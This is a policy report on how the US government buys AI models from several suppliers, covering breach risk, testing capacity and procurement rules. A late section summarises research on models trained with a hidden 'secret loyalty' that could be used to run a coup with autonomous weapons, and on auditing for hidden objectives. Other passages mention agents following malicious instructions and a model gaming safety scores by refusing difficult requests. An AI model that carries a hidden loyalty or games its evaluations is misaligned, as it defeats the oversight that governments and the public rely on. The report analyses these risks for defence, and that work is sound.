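If another company had hosted half the government's mailboxes, the stolen key could not have opened that half. The hackers would still have seen some of the contents, since an email is normally stored in both the sender's and the recipient's mailbox. And if each agency had kept a full backup of its mail with both companies, hackers could have read all of it by breaking into either one. Using several suppliers limits the damage from a breach when they serve different agencies or hold different data, but it gives attackers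 more ways to reach the data when each supplier holds all of it.

Twenty years earlier, the security experts Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) had argued in *CyberInsecurity* that because nearly everyone used Microsoft Windows, a single flaw could let an attack spread to most of the world's computers. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94 percent of the consumer operating software sold in the United States in 2002. They wrote that spare computers protect against random breakdowns, but not against an attack that can reach every computer with the same weakness. They recommended using different kinds of systems, as farmers grow more than one crop. Their publisher, a trade association, had warned against Microsoft's dominance during the company's antitrust case, though it said they had reached their conclusions independently.

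That argument was mainly about attacks that spread between machines and disable them. Buying AI models from several companies protects less than it may seem to, because some attacks work on more than one company's models. The argument also doesn't justify giving eight companies the same secret.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the Board's members, which Murray called a risky move in *Trump has fired a major cyber security investigations body*. At the time, the Board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American phone and broadband networks, according to *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board* (Puri, 2026), a newsletter hostile to the administration.

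Microsoft kept its government business. It had begun a company-wide security program, the Secure Future Initiative. In *Cyber Safety Review Board*, Board member Joyce (2024) described the company's effort to improve as significant. In May 2026 Microsoft was one of the eight companies to sign agreements for the Pentagon's classified networks. There seem to be no good public figures on whether federal agencies as a whole depend on Microsoft less than they did in 2023.

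### How often do AI suppliers get breached?

Nobody outside the companies and the government can reliably estimate q, because the known cases from 2026 are too few and too different from one another. Besides the two attacks on LiteLLM, they include the break-in by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face and a malicious version of the French developer Mistral AI's own programming package, which researchers found in May. The malicious version was part of a campaign that tampered with more than 170 other packages, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* on that attack and its incident reports. LiteLLM was not affected because it connects to Mistral's models without using the package.

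These cases show that attackers can reach AI suppliers through shared tools, leaked keys and tampered software. None involved the theft of a government's prompts from a developer. Two concern one small company whose product is open to the public, and it would be a mistake to apply its record to a developer with a Top Secret clearance. But the known cases could also understate the risk. A company may not know it has been breached, as Microsoft did not until a customer told it, and a government has good reason not to announce a breach on a classified network.

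Even a complete record of breaches would take a long time to become informative. If eight suppliers went a whole year without a breach, each supplier's risk could still be as high as 31 percent a year, using the same 5 percent cutoff as for the F-16's engines. To show that the risk is below 2 percent a year, the government would need about 150 supplier-years without a breach, or almost 19 years with eight suppliers, and the companies and their attackers would have changed a great deal by then.

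Officials may eventually get better data. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that a White House order of June 2026 created an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" involving the industry. But the public has lost the Board's members, who investigated the 2023 intrusion and pressed Microsoft into correcting its account of it.

### Keeping secrets without losing the backup

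An agency can divide its data so that no supplier sees everything. The next table compares four ways of doing this, again with an independent 2 percent risk for each supplier.

| Arrangement | Chance of some leak in a year | Average share of the data exposed | Suppliers ready to take over a task |
|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier holds everything | 2% | 2% | None |
| Eight suppliers each hold everything | 15% | 15% | Seven |
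| Eight suppliers each hold a different eighth | 15% | 2% | None |
| Eight suppliers, with each record at two of them | 15% | 4% | One |

Giving each supplier a different eighth of the data makes leaks more frequent but smaller, and on average the government loses no more data than it would with one supplier. But it then has no backup supplier for any task, because no other company has the data needed. Giving each record to two suppliers provides one backup and doubles the average loss to 4 percent, still far less than 15 percent.

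In practice, data never divides this cleanly. Some records are much more valuable than others, and a spy can combine pieces that look harmless on their own. Analysts also need to connect information from different sources, and may get worse answers from a model that sees only part of it. A shared gateway also weakens the protection. If it has its own 2 percent risk and all the data passes through it, the average loss with eight separate shares doubles to about 4 percent, and the government now has a 2 percent chance of losing everything at once.

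Running the models on systems that the government controls sacrifices less resilience. Suppliers then don't need to hold the prompts, and a model can keep working when its developer's public service goes down. But the government has to provide the computers, including enough for a standby model that may sit idle for months. New versions and fixes arrive more slowly, and the developer can't watch for misuse. The developer's weights are also stored in one more place where someone might steal them. Isolation also doesn't stop a malicious update that the government installs itself.

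Limiting the number of suppliers on the most secret networks is the least burdensome measure. In the earlier outage example, a third supplier saved only about 42 minutes of downtime a year. If each company held the same secret and had a 2 percent yearly risk of breach, adding the third would raise the yearly chance of a leak from about 4 percent to 6 percent. Few agencies would accept that extra risk to avoid 42 minutes of downtime, unless the third model did something the other two could not. Fewer suppliers also means fewer security reviews. ChatGPT alone took months of testing before it joined the unclassified portal, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026).

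However, having only two suppliers creates pressure to keep both, as NASA found with Starliner. The Pentagon could reduce that pressure by keeping a third model approved and tested on made-up data, and giving it real secrets only if one of the other two drops out. Switching to it would take longer than switching to a model already in use, but the third company would hold no secrets until then.

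## Can the government test and supervise several AI suppliers at once?

Even a spare model that never handles a real secret needs people to test it and retest it after each update. A government that buys from more developers has more testing to do, and the United States has been adding developers while cutting some of the offices that check what it buys. But testers with several models can compare them, which makes it harder for any one developer to mislead the government.

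### How the work multiplies

The number of assessments a government needs each year is roughly

assessments = developers × releases per year × networks

Each network needs its own assessment because the data, connected software and safeguards differ. As an illustration, if a developer releases four versions a year and the Pentagon runs each on three networks, testers must complete 12 assessments a year, or 48 for four such developers. If each assessment covers ten tasks, from summarizing reports to writing code, they have 480 sets of results to study.

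Four is a realistic number, since only four of the eight companies that signed with the Pentagon in May 2026 did so mainly as makers of models. The cloud and chip companies also need security reviews, but of a different kind.

A thorough assessment takes a lot of work. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from USD(R&E), the Pentagon office that oversees testing during development, says that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that the methods are still emerging. To be 95 percent sure that a model invents a fact less than once in 10,000 answers, testers would have to check about 30,000 answers and find no invented facts. For 48 assessments, that comes to 1.44 million answers, which would take one person about 12 years of full-time work to check by hand at a minute each. Software can do some of the checking, but if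 it is another AI model, it may make the same errors as the model being tested.

### Who does the testing

Several offices divide this work. Security testing for GenAI.mil involves the Defense Information Systems Agency and the National Security Agency, according to a former defense official's account in Military Times (2026). Other offices study what the models can do, how they perform in the field and whether developers keep to their contracts.

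The government's main civilian tester of advanced models is a Commerce Department center that was until recently called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to NIST's web page under the new name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and works with the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on test methods.

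CAISI received $10 million from Congress in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts the center's budget at about $15 million, including a loan from a federal technology fund. IFP estimates that the center needs $26 million a year to operate in a minimal form and $84 million to do everything the administration has assigned it. The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the center needs closer to $100 million.

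IFP puts the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 people and leave almost nothing for the computers they need to run tests. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress in July that it was hard to recruit testers who could easily earn more in the private sector.

The center's leadership has also been unstable. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center lost a new director within days in April 2026, and that the next one resigned after a few months. In October the administration was planning to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Critics fear that political officials will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer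 to the president will bring it more money.

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Congress created this office in 1983, after scandals that included rifles malfunctioning in Vietnam. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 94 people at the time, according to Military Times (2025). In a letter to Hegseth released by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), members of Congress cited a larger cut, from 126 authorized civilian posts to 30. The figures differ partly because authorized posts can include unfilled ones. The letter also reports a budget cut of almost 80 percent.

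GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that the remaining staff said they each had to cover more programs, some in fields they didn't know, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented faults. The end of a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months. The lost capacity also left some programs without the office's oversight, as the number it oversees had fallen from 265 to 173.

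These cuts mainly concern weapons, so they matter less for a chatbot that drafts memos than for a model built into a drone or a targeting system. In its *2025 Annual Report*, the test office wrote that the staff, methods and equipment used for testing had to keep pace with AI. The office may miss some fast-track weapon programs altogether. As of February 2026 it oversaw 15 of about 110 such programs, and its staff worried that the military services might choose the fast track to avoid tests.

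The Chief Digital and AI Office, which brings commercial models into the department, also lost several leaders in 2025, including the acting deputy for acquisitions and assurance, DefenseScoop reported. One official told the site that the office was "clearly in crisis". The office also abolished its chief technology officer's directorate, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’*. The department then placed the office under its research and engineering chief. Andrew Mapes, the office's acting principal deputy, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that this change had helped it "move much more quickly". The added speed helps testing only if the office still has skilled testers.

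Contracting officers also help oversee suppliers by writing the government's right to test a model into the contract and acting when a developer breaks its terms. Each additional supplier means another contract for them to negotiate and enforce. According to GAO's *DOD Should Assess Lessons Learned to Better Understand Reduction Impacts* (2026), 22 of 40 Pentagon organizations planned civilian staff cuts in at least one fiscal year from 2023 to 2025, and the 2026 budget request included more. Those figures cover civilian staff in general, so they don't show how many contracting officers left.

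### Adding ChatGPT to GenAI.mil

OpenAI announced on February 9 that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In mid-June, the company expected to launch in early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). Users got ChatGPT on August 31, nearly seven months after the announcement and about two months later than the June estimate.

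Tucker says only that the security testing took "months". Some of the seven months between the announcement and the launch may have gone to building the military version or arranging its launch. But if OpenAI released four versions a year, two newer ones would have appeared in that time. A review that starts over for every version could leave users permanently behind the latest version, or push officials to approve new versions with hardly any review.

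### Speed and waivers

Pentagon officials see slow approval as a danger in itself. One told Vincent that the department was moving at "wartime speed" so that it could deploy new abilities faster than its adversaries could adapt. The department told Congress that an Army corps had used GenAI.mil to write the full orders for a military exercise in six weeks with nine writers, a job that normally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. The example shows how much time AI can save, but not whether the orders contained more or fewer mistakes than usual.

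Slow testing also delays adding suppliers, which prolonged GenAI.mil's dependence on Google. Hegseth made a related argument for cutting the weapons test office, citing an internal review that found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" there. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes.

Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy applied the same thinking to commercial models. It labeled security authorizations, testing and contracting processes "blockers" and set up a Barrier Removal Board that can waive them. Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman objects that the strategy treats speed and oversight as a trade-off. She argues that once a board can waive a test, officials negotiate it case by case instead of requiring every product to meet it as a minimum.

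Such a system depends on people who can tell a pointless requirement from a necessary one. The Pentagon has been losing experienced acquisition staff through retirements, buyouts and layoffs. The strategy also gives those who remain more to judge, because they must favor models with "objectivity", which the strategy doesn't define, and manage risks that "any lawful use" terms shift from the developer to the government. Tillipman is mainly concerned that the power to grant waivers is growing while the ability to judge them shrinks.

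Some waivers are sensible. If a model has passed a security test and moves unchanged to a similar network, repeating every step wastes time that testers could spend on something new. A waiver is much riskier when the model will do a task nobody has tested it on. The department's case for speed is therefore stronger for duplicated paperwork than for tests of how a model behaves. Waivers also make it harder to compare suppliers, because a model whose test was waived has no result to compare with its rivals'.

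Congress has moved both to weaken and to support testing. Gledhill's *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* warns that the defense bill then before Congress would roll back testing requirements and price disclosures. But the law Congress passed for fiscal 2026 also told the defense secretary to request enough money for the weapons test office to do its job.

### What several suppliers reveal about each other

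A buyer usually knows less about a product than its maker does. Johnson, Silva and colleagues interviewed 19 employees in seven American cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and identified this gap as one of the main difficulties in buying AI. Five of the cities could not develop their own AI, so they had no product of their own to compare with a vendor's, but a second vendor can provide that comparison.

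The economist Andrei Shleifer worked out the logic in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985). Shleifer considered a regulator who sets prices for similar companies that each have a local monopoly. The regulator doesn't know how cheaply they could operate. If it pays each company's actual costs, none has a reason to economize. Shleifer's solution was to base each company's price on what the others spend:

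price for one company = total costs of the other companies / number of other companies

If three companies have unit costs of $90, $100 and $110, their prices are $105, $100 and $95. The company with the lowest costs earns $15 a unit, and the one with the highest costs loses $15. No company can raise its price by letting its costs grow, and each keeps whatever it saves. The regulator gets this result without learning how low costs could go.

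An AI tester can use rivals' performance in the same way. Suppose a model makes errors in 12 percent of a set of intelligence summaries. A sole supplier can say that the documents are difficult and no model could do better. If a rival's model makes errors in only 4 percent of the same summaries, at least eight of the 12 percentage points were avoidable. A developer that calls it impractical to give testers early access or detailed records will also struggle to maintain this if a competitor already provides them. Similarly, when Pratt faced competition from GE, it offered the Air Force warranties it had previously refused.

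The government has compared models before. For *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISSI, under its earlier name, tested three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four American ones. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as the leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The size of that gap shows that such agents don't have to be this vulnerable. But the center was comparing Chinese models with American ones, not helping an agency choose between OpenAI and Google.

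Since then the public has learned less about American models. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) published a letter about reports that the center had received orders to stop publishing its findings on advanced models. ABC News reported in November that the center had stopped making such research public. NIST still lists material on Chinese models, including one from August 2026, and draft guidance for testers. Officials can use unpublished results when they buy. But when results are unpublished, a poor one does a developer less harm because its other customers never hear of it, and nobody outside the government can check whether the comparison was fair.

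A yardstick also can't show whether the models all do badly on a question because it is hard or because they share a flaw. Developers may train their models to do well on a test they have seen. The buyer also has to be willing to act on the results. Shleifer's scheme works only if the regulator will let an inefficient company lose money, but an agency determined to keep two suppliers may be unwilling to drop the worse one.

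Even when the government can compare suppliers, it also needs access to each supplier's work. NASA could compare Starliner with Crew Dragon, but it saw too little of Boeing's work to certify the capsule confidently.

### Shared and repeated costs

The work that testers can do once for everybody is mostly preparation. Much of the rest comes back with each supplier or release.

| Work | Can suppliers share it? | When it comes back |
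|---|---|---|
| Building a test with known answers | Yes | When models outgrow it or developers learn its contents |
| Running the test and studying odd results | No | With each release |
| Reviewing the security of a cloud host | Yes, if their models run on the same host | When the host changes significantly |
| Connecting a model to a network and its data | Mostly no | With each new network or major change |
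| Negotiating and enforcing a contract | Only standard wording | With each supplier and dispute |
| Investigating an incident | Sometimes, if several models share the cause | With each incident |

In IFP's $84 million estimate, developing tests and standards costs $24.6 million a year, while running tests and monitoring the field costs $13.7 million. IFP expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would let staff move from building them to running them. That may be optimistic, because AI changes so fast. Running a test also takes a lot of work, because testers have to find the setup that brings out a model's best performance, then read hundreds of pages of its work to see whether a failure came from the model or from a faulty question.

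Comparing models also takes little extra work when they all take the same test. Four models form six pairs and eight form 28, but testers don't need a separate experiment for each pair. A computer can work out from the answers which models share errors.

Reusable authorizations also reduce the repeated work of assessing the same release on several networks. FedRAMP, the federal security program for cloud services, lets agencies rely on a review that another agency has already completed. Suppose nine-tenths of the work of assessing a release is the same on all three Pentagon networks. The first network would need a full assessment and the other two a tenth of one each, so a release would take the work of 1.2 assessments instead of three. For four developers, the yearly total would fall from 48 assessments to the equivalent of about 19.

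That is a large saving, but one developer's work would fall by the same proportion, from 12 to about five, so four developers would still need four times as much work as one. Reuse is also risky because if the first reviewer misses a flaw in a cloud host, every agency that relies on the review inherits the mistake. Approving the host also doesn't show whether a new version of the model gives good answers.

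### How much scrutiny each developer gets

The time testers can give each assessment is

days per assessment = (total staff days − days spent on shared tests) / number of assessments

Take a small team with 720 working days a year, about three people. It spends 600 days building a common test in the first year and 120 days a year maintaining it afterward. Without reusable authorizations, the remaining time works out as follows:

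| | One developer, 12 assessments | Four developers, 48 assessments |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 10 days each | 2.5 days each |
| Later years | 50 days each | 12.5 days each |
| Later years, after losing three-quarters of the staff | 5 days each | 1.25 days each |

With a fixed staff, each of the four developers always gets a quarter of the time that a single developer would. Whether that is too little depends on how long a good assessment takes. If it takes ten days, the team can't properly assess all four developers in the first year, because it would need 1,080 days, 50% more than it has. From the second year it has enough time, with 120 days to spare. If a good assessment takes 30 days, the team will never have enough time without more staff, because the repeated work is then far larger than the shared work.

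The last row assumes a cut about as large as the one at the weapons test office, which does not itself vet chatbots. With that cut, even a single developer gets only half the time it needs, so returning to one supplier would ease the problem but not solve it.

The government can use several suppliers without weakening supervision if it builds common tests, reuses work that applies to more than one supplier and hires enough people to do the rest. Comparing rival models can then make each day of testing more informative than testing one model alone. The United States has only part of this in place. It has experience in comparing models, but CAISI's $10 million appropriation did not grow as the Pentagon added developers, and the Pentagon has cut its weapons-testing staff and made tests easier to waive. Scrutiny per supplier has probably fallen, at least for the most demanding uses, though better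 automated tests could have made up some of the loss.

The Pentagon matches each model to the missions it suits best, which makes the shortage harder to overcome. If it uses one model to plan operations and another to search intelligence, testers need a separate test for each job. They also can't compare the models unless they try both on the same work.

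## Which purchasing rules would make several suppliers safer?

An agency with more AI models than it can properly test can hire more testers or buy fewer models. It can also write purchasing rules that keep weak models out and ensure that a backup works before anyone needs it. U.S. civilian agencies already follow some such rules, but many of these rules do not apply to the Pentagon's classified systems or the intelligence agencies.

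| Rule | Harm it addresses | Main cost | US status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety and security standard for every supplier | A weak model gets in because it is cheap, fast or different | Testing, and possibly fewer suppliers | Partly in force for civilian agencies; Congress has told the Pentagon to write one |
| Larger share of the work for better safety results | Developers have no reason to do more than the minimum | Reliable measurements | Optional |
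| Tested standby model for critical tasks | Users suddenly lose their main model | Perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the main contract | Apparently no general requirement |
| Portable data, prompts and tools | Leaving a supplier takes too long or costs too much | Engineering work and possibly higher prices | In force for most civilian agencies |
| Cap on suppliers, set by testing capacity | The government uses models nobody has properly tested | Less choice, and a longer wait for newcomers | Apparently not even proposed |

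### A minimum standard before price

When an agency adds up scores for price, speed and safety, a bidder can make up for weak safety with a low price. Suppose price counts for 50 percent of the total, speed for 30 and safety for 20. A bidder that scores 90, 90 and 20 gets 76 points. A more careful bidder that scores 60, 70 and 95 gets 70 and loses. If the agency first rejects every bidder with a safety score below 60, the careful bidder wins.

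Anke Allenhöfer, a German reserve officer and lawyer for a defense technology company, proposes a two-step process in the Lieber Institute's *Governing Responsible Military AI Through Defense Procurement* (2026). Bidders would first have to show that they comply with the laws of war, based on criteria that officials can verify. Those that passed would then earn extra points for qualities such as robustness and ease of auditing.

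A minimum standard also reduces the risk that extra suppliers will leak secrets. In the earlier example, one careless third supplier raised the yearly chance of a leak to almost 12 percent. If meeting the standard cut that supplier's own risk from 10 percent to 2 percent, the overall chance would be about 4 percent.

Officials have to set the passing score before they see who passes, and keep it even if only one supplier passes. Otherwise their wish for a second supplier can lead them to lower the standard, as probably happened with Starliner.

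Civilian agencies have part of such a standard. Under Vought's 2025 purchasing memo, contracts for "high-impact" uses, such as those that largely decide who gets a government benefit, must meet the minimum risk practices in a companion memo, M-25-21. Agencies must also test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable. The rules cover contracts put out for bids from September 30, 2025. The OECD's policy database entry *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), dated July 2026, still describes the purchasing memo as setting federal requirements.

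Congress has ordered a standard for the AI that the Pentagon buys but has not specified what a model must achieve to meet it. *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the law now in force, which directs the department to develop security requirements for buying AI and set up a team to write a department-wide framework for assessing models' performance and security. The law also requires testing standards for publicly available models that intelligence agencies use in classified settings. In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) calls the rules for intelligence agencies "threadbare" compared with the Biden administration's 2024 guidance. Toh argues that whether they reduce harm depends on someone turning words like "efficacy" and "safety" into concrete specifications.

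According to Toh, the same law now requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives its internal safeguards for developing autonomous weapons, explain why, and say how long it expects the waiver to last. Congress could require the same reports when the Barrier Removal Board waives a test for an AI model.

Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it, including Britain and Germany, to check whether a new weapon would be lawful before adopting it. The United States has not ratified it. Allenhöfer wants supply contracts to require companies to accept a new review whenever an update significantly changes a system. But Article 36 would not cover a model that drafts memos, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes.

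In *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence*, a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Goussac and Boulanin (2026) found it hard to establish how governments apply their commitments to responsible AI when they speed up buying. The study recommends publishing what suppliers must prove, including acceptable error rates and testing methods. This would help new suppliers, which could design for these requirements instead of discovering them during negotiations.

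### Larger shares for safer suppliers

A minimum standard gives a supplier no reason to improve once it has passed. Splitting a contract between suppliers can give them a reason if the larger share goes to the one with the better safety results.

*Continuous Competition as an Approach to Maximize Performance* (Wydler, Chang and Schultz, 2012) proposed that the Pentagon, when buying weapons, give most of the money to a main contractor and keep a second one at work throughout a program's life. In one variant, the best offer gets 90 percent and the runner-up gets 10 percent to develop part of its own design. Wydler, Chang and Schultz worked at MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government.

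Contracts split between suppliers give the largest share to the best overall offer, so a version designed for safety would need different scoring. When first place gets 90 percent of the order and second place gets 10, suppliers will compete hard to come first. If speed and price decide the winner, they have a strong reason to skimp on safety.

Wydler and colleagues, citing a RAND study, report that the Tomahawk missile's reliability rose from about 80 percent to 97 percent after a second producer joined. This is better evidence on quality than most missile research provides, but it compares the same missile before and after the change, and manufacturers usually improve with practice even without a competitor.

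The reward for AI developers would be modest. Suppose an agency awards a fifth of a $200 million, two-year contract based on safety results. That share would bring in $40 million of revenue and, at a 20% profit margin, $8 million of profit. The profit would pay for about 11 extra testers for the two years, at $350,000 a year each. A developer might hire them to win that share of the contract, but it would not redesign its main model.

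Allenhöfer suggests increasing the reward by having several large buyers adopt similar criteria, which would give companies reason to build them into everything they sell. An American agency and its allies could agree on a common test and each reward good results.

The measurements also have to be hard to game. If an agency gives more work to developers that report fewer incidents, developers have an incentive to underreport them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a surgeon who keeps a low death rate "by refusing the sick". A model could similarly earn a good safety score by declining every difficult request. The agency should therefore use its own hidden tests, count refusals of legitimate work as failures, and reward developers for reporting incidents quickly.

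Vought's memo already encourages civilian agencies to tie payments to performance, though it does not require them to reward safety. According to Field's *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (2026), the House version of the fiscal 2027 defense bill would restrict contests in which the cheapest acceptable bid wins. That would give the Pentagon more room to pay for quality above the minimum.

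The House passed its defense bill on July 22 by 216 votes to 212 (Stassis, 2026, *House passes $1.15 trillion defense bill in near party-line vote*). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) had sent its own version to the full Senate on June 15. The Senate text was still the committee's version in mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared the two bills in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*.

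### A standby that works on the day

Wydler and colleagues also come closest to proposing a standby contractor and estimating its cost. They would keep the second contractor under contract for perhaps 5 to 10 percent of the main contractor's costs. Without a standby, they say, the government would need a new competition, which takes 12 to 18 months for a major program, often not counting the handover.

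Keeping an AI model ready may be cheaper than keeping a weapons maker ready, because the developer has already trained the model for its other customers. The government would pay mainly to connect and test it, and to maintain a second set of prompts. The standby is worth having when

chance of sudden loss × months without a model × cost of each month > cost of the standby

where the chance of loss and the cost of the standby are both per year. Suppose the main service costs $100 million a year and the standby $7.5 million. If there is a 5 percent chance each year of losing the main model without warning, and preparing a replacement from scratch takes four months, the standby pays for itself when a month without a model costs more than $37.5 million. For a platform with Maven's 80,000 users, that is about $470 of lost work per user. The standby would be good value for targeting and intelligence,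 and poor value for a tool that tidies up emails.

These figures assume that the standby works. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that the authority to stop an AI system "is a claim, not a fact" if nobody has used or tested it. The same is true of an untested backup. An agency could move a tenth of its users to the standby for one day each quarter, give them some of the same tasks as the other users, and record how much slower or less accurate they are. The drill would take some working time, but users would learn the second model's typical mistakes before an emergency. It would not protect them from errors that both models make.

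None of the federal AI rules described above appears to require such a drill, or even a standby. Some lawmakers are willing to require second sources for hardware, though. The Senate committee's defense bill would do so for the rocket motors of certain munitions, according to Field.

### Portable data, prompts and tools

An agency can change suppliers faster if it owns what it has built around the model. The lock-in protections in Vought's memo can include rights to code and models that a company produces under a civilian contract. When an agency decides not to renew, it has to work out with the supplier how to transfer data and anything derived from it. The memo also suggests favoring suppliers that document their work well or avoid discounts that push a buyer to spend everything with one company. M-25-21 also has agencies keep the right to reuse and share AI code and models where the law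 allows, according to a legal summary on JD Supra.

These rights do not include a copy of Claude or ChatGPT, which the developers trained at their own expense. The memo's examples don't mention prompts, so a careful agency would list them in the contract. The agency's most useful possession may be a large set of its own test cases with correct answers, because staff can use it to adjust the prompts for any new model and check the result.

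The memo exempts national security systems, where the need was greatest in 2026. For the intelligence agencies, the current defense act calls for model contract terms that make systems easier to connect and reduce dependence on proprietary information, but Toh notes that agencies do not have to use them.

Senators Elizabeth Warren and Eric Schmitt have tried to set firmer rules for the Pentagon. Their first bill died in committee at the end of 2024, according to MeriTalk's *DoD AI Cloud Competition Bill Getting New Life in Senate*. They tried again in May 2025, with supporters from both parties in the House, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025). In a summary, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2025) warns that consolidation can lead to higher prices and "concentration of risk."

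The text of the U.S. Senate's *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025) would require:

- a competition for every purchase of cloud computing, data systems or large AI models;
- a preference for technology that lets data and programs move between clouds, unless this is infeasible or a substantial danger to national security;
- penalties for AI and cloud companies that use government data without permission, for instance to train commercial products;
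- yearly public reports on competition in the AI market.

The Senate referred the bill to the Armed Services Committee, and it does not appear to have gone further. One of its ideas appears again in the committee's fiscal 2027 defense bill, which would bar companies from using the Pentagon's data to train commercial models.

The Warren–Schmitt bill would make it easier for the Pentagon to leave a supplier, but it would not guarantee that the Pentagon had more than one, because one company could win every competition. The bill also sets no minimum score for the models.

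The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and to phase out switching fees. Because the law covers private customers too, providers have more reason to make switching easy than they would for one government contract. But an agency that moves its files to another cloud still has to test another model.

### How many suppliers can the testers handle?

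There seems to be no published proposal to cap the number of AI suppliers according to testing capacity, but the calculation is simple:

maximum developers = (total staff days − days spent on shared tests) / days needed per developer

The small team in the earlier staffing example could handle five developers if each assessment takes 10 days, but only one if each takes 30. If the team could reuse most of its work across networks, it could handle four developers even with 30-day assessments.

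A cap on the number of models should apply only to critical tasks, since an agency can safely try many models on low-risk work. Even then, an agency with too few testers would have to go back to one supplier, and officials could use the cap to keep out a company they disliked. It would work better to let an agency add a model for critical tasks only after its testers had finished testing the ones already used for them. Officials who wanted more choice would then have to pay for more testers.

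The defense act now in force bars the Pentagon from eliminating certain cybersecurity testing teams unless it first provides a certification to Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service. But the act does not tie the number of AI suppliers to the number of people who can check them.

### Several developers as a check on power

The rules so far deal mostly with accidents, spies and lost service. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar warn of a deliberate seizure of power. They say someone inside an AI company could train a model to have a "secret loyalty", a hidden tendency to serve that person. If the military then used the model to build or run autonomous weapons, the person could order those weapons to carry out a coup. The loyalty might be in place long before the military began its checks, because a company's older models could pass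 it on to newer ones they help to build.

They recommend that militaries build such systems with AI from several independent developers. If the developers were about equally capable, their models could monitor each other, and outside experts would know enough to audit each company's work. They call their proposed rules preliminary.

Shared flaws weaken this argument less than they weaken the case for a second opinion. Models from different companies can pick up the same mistakes from similar training material, but a loyalty that one executive planted would normally exist only in that company's models, unless a rival trained on those models' outputs or used them to write code. Forethought similarly notes that separate weapons makers would still share a single point of failure if they all relied on one developer's AI.

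Whether buying from several suppliers is safer depends on how the military combines their models. Suppose each of four developers has a 1 percent chance of harboring a secret loyalty. If each developer's model controls its own group of weapons, the chance that at least one group is compromised is almost 4 percent, compared with 1 percent for a single supplier. One compromised group might be enough for a coup. Forethought points out that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967.

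If instead two developers' models must both approve an order, the chance that both are compromised is 0.01 percent, or about 0.11 percent if a tenth of each model's risk comes from a cause they share. Requiring both approvals also blocks more legitimate orders. If each model wrongly blocks 1 percent of them, and the two rarely block the same ones, the pair blocks about 2 percent.

The same attack could still compromise both models, and a hidden loyalty is hard to find from outside. Forethought mentions an experiment by Marks and colleagues in which auditors looked for a model's hidden objective. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. A minimum standard for weapons should therefore require that independent auditors have access to training data, however many suppliers there are.

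Buying from several developers also does little to prevent a coup by a country's own leader. A president could openly demand models that obey the president and replace any developer that refused, much as the Pentagon replaced Anthropic over its two limits. Forethought wants contracts to let both the government and the company veto especially dangerous uses, and wants large groups of autonomous weapons to require approval from several officials. Without protections like these, buying from many obedient suppliers shifts power from company executives to the government.

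### Could strict standards bring back a single supplier?

When security vetting takes as long as Anthropic's, a large developer can spread the cost over many customers, but a startup hoping for one small contract may not attempt it.

The government can make it cheaper for newcomers to meet the standard without lowering the standard itself, which would defeat its purpose. According to Field, the Senate committee's defense bill would create grants to help small businesses and new entrants get a cybersecurity certificate that the Pentagon uses for contractors. An agency can also pay to test a newcomer and start it on work that involves no secrets. If only one company still passes, the agency is better off depending on it for a while, with a plan to work by hand if it fails, than giving critical work to a model that did not pass.

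### Contracts, laws and government staff

Purchasing rules can also disappear quickly. The Biden administration's memo on buying AI lasted about six months before Vought replaced it. The contracts are mostly private. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) favors using procurement to make AI safer but does not claim that market forces alone can protect the public. Allenhöfer likewise calls regulation essential and procurement a complement to it.

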